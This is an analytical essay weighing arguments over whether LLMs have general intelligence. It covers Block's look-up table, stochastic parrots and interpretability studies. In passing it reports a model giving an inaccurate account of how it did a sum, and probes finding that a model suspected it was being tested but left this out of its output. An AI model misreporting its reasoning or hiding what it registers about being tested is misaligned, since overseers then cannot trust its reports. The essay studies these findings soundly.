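Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, offer a wider range of evidence, with ordinary conversation at the bottom. From the passages that Daily Nous quotes, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
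2. Current LLMs provide behavioural evidence at least as strong as the evidence we accept from individual people.
3. The same evidence should lead to the same conclusion about a person and a machine, unless some other relevant fact separates them.
4. So we should credit current LLMs with general intelligence.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, problem-solving at the level of a PhD in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that the best models already meet the first two levels. They don't require the third, because hardly any human reaches it and nobody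 concludes that the rest of us lack general intelligence. They also don't require perfection or a mind built like a human one.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, and it does not claim that intelligence is nothing more than behaviour. If a student solves one hard problem after another, her intelligence explains this better than luck does, and each further success strengthens the case. Her successes count for much less once we learn that she had the answer sheet. The inference can therefore be reasonable in one case and unreasonable in another that looks identical from outside. Most published replies try to show that LLMs in some way resemble the student with the answer sheet. The exception in the third premise allows for such replies.

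*Turing cycles*, the blog post that doubted whether intelligence is one sort of thing, raises the smaller complaint that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The latter term comes with expectations from industry and earlier research, so someone can accept the conclusion about general intelligence and still deny that AGI has arrived.

### How good the performance is

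The second premise is factual, and the evidence for it has grown since the *Nature* article came out in February 2026. The evidence is clearest in mathematics because other people can check the results. In 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires original proofs. One of the philosophers and scientists who commented on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cited that result as evidence of intelligence.

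AI's results in research mathematics looked less impressive at that point. Another commenter there quoted researchers who had just used AI on Paul Erdős's open problems. They wrote that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems they answered. Four earlier AI solutions had turned out to repeat published results, and the team suspected that humans had also found the others years ago but hadn't thought them worth publishing. The unit distance proof followed a few months later. Experts had not solved that problem, and the proof disproved something most of them believed.

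Nine outside mathematicians checked the unit distance proof, so its correctness no longer depends on OpenAI's word, though the claim that a general-purpose model produced it still does. The 722 papers of October 2026 are weaker evidence so far, because the count is OpenAI's own and includes some papers it has retracted.

Low scores should also be dated. One sceptical commenter on Leiter Reports cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions written by specialists, on which the best models of early 2025 scored between 2% and 14%. A computer vision researcher replied that a whole generation of models had appeared since then. He thought the real failings lay in tasks that were too long, where models lose focus and stray from the task, but by "too long" he already meant several hours of work. He gave this informal estimate in February 2026 and described himself as no booster of LLMs.

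Proving theorems shows depth in one domain, but the expert level requires depth in several. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, reports that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. If so, they fall short of the expert level in that respect, though many intelligent people also reason like law students. Another commenter objected to comparing LLMs with people, because an LLM has a vast memory and enormous amounts of data and energy, and a person with the same resources might do at least as well. The commenter likened the comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. This objection would matter a great deal to Chollet, who defines intelligence by efficiency, but less to Chen and colleagues, who define it only by what a system can do.

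### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass as intelligent in every possible conversation without being intelligent. The machine is a counterexample to the intuition that, although a person can fake pain without feeling any, anyone who could fake intelligence that thoroughly would have to be intelligent.

Block first improved the definition he meant to attack. Human judges make a poor standard, since they may fall for a simple program or reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style. He therefore removed the judge. On the revised definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs, whatever they may be. The machine that meets this definition works as follows:

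1. Programmers choose a maximum length for a conversation and list every sensible conversation that fits within it.
2. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
3. The interrogator types another sentence. The machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, picks one again and prints the next line.

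If the interrogator asks about its weekend, the machine may pick a conversation in which someone went fishing. If the next question is about the fish, it will find a conversation that continues from there. It will always have a sensible reply. Yet it only searches a list, and Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. The programmers did all the thinking when they decided which conversations were sensible.

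Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. In his view, the processing need not be human. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then found that their psychology worked quite differently from ours, calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism", he wrote. His argument rules out only one way of producing replies.

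Nobody could build the table. Take a conversation of only 100 tokens, perhaps 75 words, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible sequences is

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

Most possible token sequences are gibberish, and the programmers need only the sensible ones. Even if just ten tokens made sense at each step, the table would still need $10^{100}$ entries, or $10^{20}$ for each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

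Even if each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could store a whole conversation, together they would cover fewer than $10^{12}$ of those $10^{100}$. An LLM may well have memorised particular passages and can repeat them, but it cannot handle arbitrary conversations by looking each one up. It must compute most of its replies from something far more compact than a list, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out what that is.

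Tim Maudlin, the philosopher who defended a process view of intelligence, thinks the size of the table doesn't matter, and as far as Block's argument goes, he is right. If an unintelligent system of any size could give all the right replies, then intelligence does not consist in giving the right replies. In the comments on Daily Nous, he also contends that LLMs prove such a system need not be larger than the universe. That assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute. We know the table isn't intelligent because we know that it retrieves finished conversations. To conclude the same about an LLM, someone would have to show that the way it produces replies is no better.

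Block's table also does not refute the first premise. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* separates the metaphysical question about AI from the epistemological one, which helps here. Block's example concerns what intelligence is, while Chen and colleagues make a claim about how we find out who has it, and evidence can be good without being infallible. My neighbour could in principle be reciting from such a table too, but that possibility gives me no reason to doubt my neighbour's intelligence.

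### Where a system comes from

Maudlin's own objection is about evidence, and it is harder to answer. He argues that when we credit a person with intelligence, we rely not only on behaviour but also on knowing that the person is human, has a normal brain and isn't secretly reading the answers from a phone. He compares this with buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree. It would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had spent a lot of time making things that only look like fruit, and that the shop might stock them. Engineers built LLMs, which never grew up or went to school. Maudlin doesn't think it is biased to take that into account, since an inference to the best explanation should use all the information available. He answered "No, of course not" when asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself.

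Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, also argues that engineers designed LLMs to produce the signs that people take for thought, so it is circular to evaluate the models by those same signs. This is a good reason to discount fluent, thoughtful-sounding conversation. The objection is weaker when success doesn't depend on human impressions. Salvaggio himself allows that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Similarly, nine mathematicians checked the unit distance proof for errors, and a persuasive tone would not have helped it pass.

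Some scientists would discount behaviour even more. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines their advice, which responds to the human habit of seeing minds everywhere. They hold that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive capacity unless the system also has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. If $C$ is the capacity, $B$ the behaviour and $T$ the feature, the rule for a system without the feature is

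$$P(C \mid B, \neg T) = P(C \mid \neg T)$$

The left side is the probability that a system without the feature has the capacity, given its behaviour. The right side is the same probability without any information about its behaviour. Since the two are equal, no amount of behaviour is evidence about whether such a system has the capacity. The rule works well for the look-up table. Applying it to LLMs requires specifying the feature, and "being a living thing" would exclude every machine in advance. The rule also has an awkward consequence for safety research, where evaluators test models' behaviour to find out whether they can deceive. If an LLM lacks the feature, those tests provide no evidence about whether it has that capacity.

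A thought experiment helps show how much a system's origin can prove. Suppose astronomers recover an alien probe with a working computer. The computer has been picking up our broadcasts, and it converses in English, proves theorems and fixes faulty programs. Most people would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues count on a similar reaction when, in a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they mention a disembodied alien that communicates by radio. Now suppose engineers copy the computer's memory and find exactly the same parameters as those of an LLM that a company on Earth released the year before.

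The two systems now give the same replies to the same prompts and compute them in the same way. If intelligence concerns what a system can do, or how it does it, then either both are intelligent or neither is. Chollet's definition could still distinguish them, because the aliens might have needed far less training data to arrive at the same parameters. Otherwise, the origin of the parameters can only be evidence of whether a system is intelligent, not part of what makes it intelligent.

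Maudlin can accept this. He said that he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence because it had presumably evolved, and he could reasonably become less confident on learning that the aliens had trained the probe's computer on our broadcasts. His reason would be that the computer might be repeating what it had received, and people could test this by setting it problems that no broadcast had ever answered. Engineers could also examine how the computer produces its replies, just as someone who suspects that an apple is wax can cut it open. The more they found out, the less the computer's history would add. Researchers only partly understand today's LLMs, so for now the history of these models is still some evidence of whether they are intelligent.

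A commenter on Leiter Reports says that the humans whose writing the software aggregates are intelligent and the software is not. This is plainly true of Block's table, because a person had approved every reply in advance. It fits the unit distance proof less well, because people had written down all the techniques but no one had combined them to refute Erdős's conjecture.

### Whether only one of the two is a black box

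In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in reply, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) disputes the third premise. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and compare their outputs, and that this symmetry is "fictitious". Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon from which we get the concept, and no one fully understands how the mind produces it. Engineers designed LLMs and know that they operate by "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci considers this mechanism sufficient to explain an LLM's behaviour, whereas for human behaviour we have no alternative explanation to intelligence.

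He is right that the two cases differ in what we know, but it is doubtful that the known mechanism explains the behaviour. If the alien probe carried a manual explaining that its makers had adjusted the computer's parameters until it predicted the next symbol well, the engineers would learn what the makers had rewarded. They would not learn how the computer had proved a particular theorem, or why it had succeeded with that one and failed with another. "Optimisation of token prediction" likewise describes a general training goal, and it covers only part of the training, since developers now also reward models for solving problems. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Turing had anticipated this situation. He wanted to admit machines to his game even if their makers, having used largely experimental methods, could not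 satisfactorily describe how they worked.

Even a full account of the mechanism would not necessarily rule out intelligence as an explanation. An engineer could in principle explain each move of a chess program by listing which transistors switched on and off, but it would still be true that the program moved its queen because the queen was under attack. Similarly, if neuroscientists one day trace every step by which a brain solves an equation, they will not have shown that the person was unintelligent.

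This is a problem for Vannacci's standard. He writes that to establish artificial general intelligence, we would need evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". If "mechanism" covers everything the system computes, no machine could ever meet this standard, because whatever a machine does results from its mechanism. Yet Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. He may mean only that LLMs exploit nothing more than surface regularities in text. His standard would then make sense, but it would rest on a claim about the network's internal workings, which experiments can test.

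### The same answers by different routes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of another reply to the *Nature* article, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the inference from similar outputs to similar capacities. Their first example is a 1964 experiment in which two researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen. They argue that such a performance does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task the birds had learned.

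Their second example compares LLMs with human evaluators who judged the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often matched the humans'. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, citing the lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models gave confident ratings in the same cases, even when the uncertainty was noted in the material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues infer that the models reached the matching ratings by a different process, producing plausible wording instead of weighing evidence.

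The general principle is sound, and Block's table is an extreme case of it. But a process can differ from ours and still be intelligent. Block's Martians reached the same answers as we do by other means, and so would the machine Turing imagined, whose thinking is very different from a man's. Anyone who objects to a process because it differs from ours has to say what ours contains that the other lacks, and why intelligence requires it.

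The news study gives them a good candidate, since noticing that one doesn't know enough is plausibly part of judging well. But the researchers found this difference by looking at behaviour, specifically the confidence of the models' ratings and the considerations that people cited. The study therefore counts against the second premise, at least for judgement under uncertainty and for the models tested, and is a reason to look at more kinds of behaviour than the final answer. It does not support the view that behaviour is the wrong place to look. Even with the pigeons, the natural way to find out what they had learned would be to show them more unusual pictures, such as a statue or a crowd seen from above, and watch where they peck.

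Quattrociocchi and colleagues also doubt that high scores are strong evidence of intelligence. They argue that developers train models on the tests themselves, or on material that closely resembles them, and that the resulting systems do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests. Such a model would be like a student who has seen the answer sheet, but whether this explains a given score depends on what was in the training data. They also cite economic forecasts, including an estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is weaker evidence, because productivity also depends on how quickly firms change the way they work.

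They also had a reply to mathematical successes. Citing Terence Tao, they attributed the solutions to Erdős problems to rapid search and the recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had looked at them. They wrote this before May 2026. The planar unit distance problem was not obscure, and one of the mathematicians who later checked the proof had tried to find a counterexample himself. Their point about search and recombination could still apply, since Thomas Bloom also credited the model with patience and a command of many techniques. But mathematicians recombine existing techniques too, and we usually give them credit for finding a combination that everyone else has missed.

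## The claim that a next-word predictor cannot be intelligent

Some critics think that the way developers train LLMs already settles whether they are intelligent, however well the models perform. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train LLMs to predict the next token.
2. A system trained to predict tokens learns only surface regularities in text.
3. Applying surface regularities is not intelligence.
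4. So LLMs are not intelligent.

A surface regularity is a tendency of certain words to follow or accompany others. A program can exploit this tendency without representing anything the words are about. For example, "Year" nearly always follows "Happy New", so a table of counts is enough to predict it. The sentence "Anna put the key in the drawer, moved it to the shelf and later took it from the…" is harder to complete, because "drawer" and "shelf" are both likely words and the right one depends on where the key is. According to the argument, an LLM that correctly writes "shelf" still relies on something like a table of counts, though a far more elaborate one.

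People often shorten this argument to the remark that an LLM is "just a next-token predictor". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call such remarks "Justaism", a label they trace to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They object that "just" implies that LLMs lack some essential capacity, and that speakers rarely say which one. The four-step version is better because it makes a testable claim about what LLMs learn.

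### Stochastic parrots

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who discussed systems such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They argued that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, but "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

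Bender and colleagues also explained why the output seems meaningful. People in conversation have intentions, rely on shared knowledge and keep track of what the other person thinks. Readers bring the same habits to any text and form a picture of its writer, even one they know nothing about. In one example, GPT-3 continued a prompt about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, with further questions and answers, including a long career history of the group's leader. The text reads as if someone who knows the subject wrote it. They argued that the reader supplies the coherence, because nobody meant anything by the text.

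The paper is narrower than its reputation suggests. Much of it is about other problems: web text over-represents the views of privileged people, developers collect more data than they can document, and researchers work on beating language tests when they could have worked on something else. Its claim that "no actual language understanding is taking place" counts against intelligence only if intelligence requires understanding. Bender and colleagues also thought that what BERT and GPT-3 learn about the structure of language was an interesting question.

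One of their reasons for the verdict was that researchers had carefully altered the test questions and shown that the models relied on accidental clues. That was good evidence about BERT and its relatives, but each later model needs its own tests. They also argued that the training text contains only linguistic form and no meaning, which would limit learning from text whatever the training goal.

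They also made the bolder claim that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the world" and "can't have been", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged or changes, which a system uses to produce its outputs. Researchers can look for one inside a network.

Bender repeated the comparison in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and likened it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. This can't be literally true, since a toy like that would almost never write a working program. She may have meant that the same process produces true and false outputs and that nothing in it responds to truth, which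 is also a claim about mechanism.

### From a training goal to an ability

The argument depends on an inference from how developers train a model to what the model can do. Keller and Eisenmann quote a clear example from 2023. The ethicist David Leslie concluded that LLMs stitch together strings of symbols based on how often they occur together, and so "lack the basic capacities for intersubjectivity, semantics and ontology".

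Hussain and colleagues test this step by applying it to people. Evolution favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, so by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", yet nobody concludes that humans can't think. This simple goal still produced complicated creatures, because friendship, planning and an accurate memory for places all helped our ancestors to have surviving children. Hussain and colleagues call such sub-goals instrumental objectives, and argue that prediction could produce them too.

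The comparison is imperfect, and they list some of the differences. Our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of online text, they had to compete for resources, and they had nervous systems complex enough to take advantage of these conditions. One could add that bacteria are also next-child producers, and most have stayed simple for billions of years. The analogy therefore shows that a system with a simple goal need not be simple, but it gives little reason to expect that any particular simple goal will produce intelligence.

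A better reason to think text prediction could lead to intelligence is that people with aims and knowledge wrote the text, so a network that captures those aims will predict it better. Hussain and colleagues also mention theories on which the brain itself works largely by prediction, constantly guessing its next sensory input and correcting the error. If prediction were too simple a goal to produce cognition, those theories would imply that humans have none. This argument only applies to people who accept such theories, and they can still reply that an LLM predicts words rather than sensory input.

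Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that "next-token prediction" covers many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" means doing arithmetic, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" means drawing a conclusion. Training on varied text therefore includes many exercises in reasoning.

The training penalty shows how this matters. Suppose the text reads "47 + 38 = 85". If a network has learned only that a two-digit number comes next, it spreads its probability over 90 candidates, and its penalty is

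$$-\ln\frac{1}{90} \approx 4.5$$

A network that can add gives 85 a probability close to 1 and receives almost no penalty. Since training adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty, it pushes the network towards any method that gets sums right. Addition would do this, but so would memorising the most common sums or using rough rules that usually work. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that an LLM may fail to learn to reason from its examples, but they argue that nothing about the training goal prevents it from learning to do so.

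The first premise is also incomplete, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that now follows pre-training. Hussain and colleagues note, though, that the vast majority of data and computation still went into pre-training in 2025. A defender of the argument could say that the later stages only strengthen patterns already learned through prediction. That may be true of some abilities, but researchers would have to find out which.

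### Two descriptions of one system

Some people base the argument on what an LLM does when it answers, rather than on how it was trained. They say it is only multiplying matrices or choosing a likely token. But a low-level description need not exclude a higher-level one, as the example of the chess program's transistors showed, and Gilestro points out that no single neuron reasons either.

Keller and Eisenmann make the point more precise using the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that we need to understand an information-processing system on three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For LLMs, engineers know the training goal, the hardware, and every matrix multiplication. They mostly don't know the procedure by which a particular network gets from a particular question to an answer, and the dispute about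 surface regularities is about that procedure.

Low-level explanations do sometimes displace mental ones. Grzankowski and colleagues say this happens only when the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and the low-level one is better. They think both conditions are plausibly met when an LLM reports having feelings. Its training text is full of people describing theirs, which accounts for the report without any feelings in the model. The same reasoning works when an LLM produces a well-known joke or a textbook proof. It is much less convincing for a proof that nobody had written down, because the training text then contains the ideas the proof uses but not the proof itself.

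Knowing a model's training goal, like reading the alien probe's manual, doesn't tell us which tasks the model will manage. Grzankowski and colleagues contrast this with the hypothesis that a model keeps track of what the characters in a story believe. That hypothesis predicts that the model will also succeed with new stories, and it could turn out to be false. The hypothesis that the model only matches superficial patterns predicts that it will fail with them. Both are compatible with next-token training, so knowing that a model was trained this way doesn't show which is true.

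Grzankowski and colleagues apply the same standard to Bender's claim that LLM text can't involve a model of the reader. Establishing the claim would require showing that no such model formed at any stage of training. They consider it unlikely that none formed during training with human feedback, in which the reward comes from a second network that estimates what people will prefer. Representing people's wishes would help an LLM earn that reward. Two of the four wrote the paper while working at Google, which sells LLMs. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but it also doesn't show that LLMs have such representations.

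### How much a network could store

A network's size is a first limit on what it can have learned. Gilestro uses the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters, about 70 billion at two bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes. He puts the training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, without giving a source, and concludes that the model is 30 to 100 times too small to contain it.

That comparison slightly overstates the case, because compression makes text much smaller. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, and a plain text file uses eight. An ideal compression program might therefore shrink the text to about an eighth of its size without losing any information.

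| Training text | Size relative to the model | Size after ideal compression | Compressed size relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 TB | 29 times | 0.5 TB | 3.6 times |
| 15 TB | 107 times | 1.9 TB | 13 times |

The text doesn't fit even then, so an LLM can't store everything it was trained on, just as it can't store a table of every possible conversation.

The model can still store some of its training text. One per cent of 4 TB is 40 GB, which fits easily into 140 GB and is equivalent to 40,000 uncompressed novels at about one megabyte each. A test with a few thousand questions takes up only a few megabytes. The size argument therefore does not rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, and Gilestro says so.

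A second gap is that a network can save space by discarding detail, and what it keeps may be superficial. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table showing how often each token follows each other token has 2.5 billion entries, far fewer than Llama has parameters. The table summarizes the text compactly but contains only surface regularities. Gilestro makes a similar point about gzip, a common compression program that exploits repetition without comprehending anything. To find out what an LLM has kept, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

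### The board inside a network

Their main tool is the probe. As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for many inputs for which they already know some fact, such as whether a sentence is true, and then train a small separate program to recover that fact from the activations. If the program also succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information. Neuroscientists do something similar with brain scans, but Keller and Eisenmann note that each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read every activation in an LLM exactly.

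Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which Bürger and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, while it processed true and false statements. Using activations from the twelfth layer, the probe distinguished unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy. This counts against the idea that nothing inside an LLM responds to truth. Keller and Eisenmann infer that a model may sometimes give a wrong answer even though its earlier layers have already separated true from false.

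A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Researchers therefore also intervene. They change the activations to encode a different fact, let the network continue, and check whether its output changes as that fact would require.

Li and colleagues used both methods in a 2022 experiment on Othello, a two-player game in which each disc placed on an eight-by-eight board must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next move in millions of games written as lists of squares. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, or told it that there was a board.

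After training on randomly generated games, the network proposed an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions. It hadn't memorised the games, because it did almost as well when trained without a quarter of the possible openings. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the colour of every disc, which changes during the game. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network.

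The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe read, say, a white disc as black, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the training data could not have contained the right continuations for them. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves.

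The experiment is a counterexample to the premise that a system trained to predict tokens learns only surface regularities. Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text could be grounded in any model of the world, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with anyone. The experiment refutes that reason, since the Othello network formed a model of its small world without such training.

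Othello is a very favourable case because the list of moves fixes the board completely, whereas a newspaper article leaves out most of what it describes. Gilestro lists later studies that move closer to ordinary language. A chess network with 50 million parameters represents the board, the right to castle and an estimate of the player's skill, which researchers can adjust. In Meta's Llama-2 models, probes recovered the latitude and longitude of cities and the dates of historical events. Researchers at Anthropic split the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet into about 34 million features, patterns that each correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or deception. When they fixed a feature at a high value, the model's behaviour changed predictably.

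These results vary in strength. Articles mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones, so word counts already contain a rough map, and a probe could find it even if LLMs only used such counts. The chess and Claude studies are stronger evidence because they include interventions. Gilestro himself allows that a sceptic could read all of these results as showing representations that help with prediction but do not yet amount to understanding. A sceptic who reads them this way can no longer claim that LLMs learn only surface regularities.

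### Learned procedures

Besides representing a situation, a network may learn a procedure for working something out. The clearest known example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0. On this clock, adding 100 and 50 takes you past the top and round to 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible sums.

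At first it memorised. It got the training sums right and failed on the rest. After much more training, it fairly suddenly began to get almost all the unseen sums right, a change that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos\big(w(a+b)\big) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

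Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to be added, and $k$ is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. The network gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With $k=1$, the answer next to the correct one scores 0.998, too close to 1 to tell the two apart reliably. With $k=14$ it scores 0.71, and with $k=52$ it scores −0.97. The network adds up the scores for several values of $k$, which gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

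Nobody had programmed this method into the network. Its training goal stayed the same, but it relied on memorisation at first and later used a general algorithm. This directly demonstrates that the goal does not determine what a system learns. But the network was tiny and performed only this task, and an LLM has no comparable pressure to perfect any single skill.

Researchers have found procedures in actual language models as well. Gilestro describes work by Wang and colleagues (2022) on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers traced this to 26 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, which fall into seven groups. Some detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The procedure works with names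 in general, so it is more than a memory of particular sentences. But it tracks only which name has been repeated, and doesn't require any idea of what a drink or a shop is. The argument has no category for a procedure like this, which falls somewhere between a surface regularity and a world model.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced longer chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Keller and Eisenmann explain the method, circuit tracing, which works out how the features active for one prompt influence one another and the output. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first, and these combined with the request for a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This change shows that the model had combined two facts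 in sequence. The first answer alone would not have shown this, because the model could also have produced it from a memory of the words "Dallas" and "Austin" appearing together.

The researchers also asked the model for rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, features for possible rhyme words were already active, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", the model planned to finish with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". An LLM can therefore plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time.

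To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of features to estimate the answer and another to work out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead gave the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. Its explanation matched what people write about addition rather than what the features had done, so an LLM's own account of its reasoning is poor evidence about the mechanism.

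More recently, Gilestro reports, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) trained networks to describe any set of a model's activations in plain language. The researchers tested the descriptions by using them to alter the model's activations, and its behaviour changed in line with the descriptions. Some descriptions included information that the model had left out of its output, such as a suspicion that it was being tested. Researchers can use such descriptions to compare what a model represents with what it writes.

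Keller and Eisenmann acknowledge that little of this generalises so far. Tracing takes a lot of manual work, succeeds only for some prompts and leaves many features unexplained. When researchers used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in GPT-2, the descriptions fitted more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. So researchers have shown that LLMs contain some procedures of this kind, but not how much of what LLMs do depends on them.

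### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

Other experiments show that good predictions can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models then gave valid directions nearly all the time, which could wrongly suggest that they had learned a street map.

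Vafa and colleagues tested this by comparing different routes that bring a taxi to the same junction, with the same destination still ahead. The same onward turns are possible after either route, so a system with a coherent map would treat the two alike, but the models often did not. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing the models to find detours, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

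An Othello network trained on random games passed the same tests much more often than one trained on real championship games, whose players make only a small selection of the possible moves. Training on random routes through Manhattan also produced a better map than training on efficient ones. What a network learns thus depends heavily on whether predicting its training data requires keeping track of the whole situation. This complicates the argument for both sides, because human text is neither random nor efficient, and nobody knows in advance which parts of the world it covers thoroughly enough.

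A second study from 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, moved from streets to planets. Vafa and a partly different group trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their positions very accurately. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers gave the network some further training to predict forces and looked for the formula that best described its answers. It was not Newton's formula, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. The network seemed to have learned tricks that suited the prediction of orbits and did not carry over to a closely related question.

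A network that predicts orbits accurately without learning the law of gravitation does not necessarily lack intelligence. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing that law, which Newton published more than half a century after Kepler's death. But Kepler's example also shows that describing orbits is far from knowing the law that explains them, so a network's accurate predictions alone do not show that it has learned the law.

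LLMs also do some of their arithmetic with many local rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined how several language models do simple sums. It found neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers, such as an answer within a certain range, and make the matching answers slightly more likely. No single neuron does the sum, but enough of them together usually produce the right number. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, and contrasts it with both memorised answers and a proper algorithm.

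The addition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like a tidier version of this, with one path for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit. People use such shortcuts too. Someone who sees that 36 + 59 must be about 95 and must end in 5 has worked out the sum, though in an unusual way. A collection of rules becomes a problem when none of them fits a question, and a network with such a collection may give no sign that this has happened.

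### Which version of the argument survives

The second premise is very strong because of the word "only", and the Othello experiment is enough to refute it. Training on token prediction can lead a network to form and use a model of a situation, and it has produced general procedures in other networks. Anyone who infers from the training goal alone that an LLM has learned only surface regularities would have to explain why the inference fails for those networks but holds for the LLM.

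A more modest claim survives, that for any particular ability an LLM may be relying on memorised passages or a patchwork of local rules, even if its answers are excellent. The taxi and planet experiments show that this happens and that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal it. This claim has to be argued separately for each ability, with evidence about the mechanism or tests on situations the rules would not cover, and it is not a general claim about intelligence. It is also more useful than the general claim, because it predicts where a model will fail.

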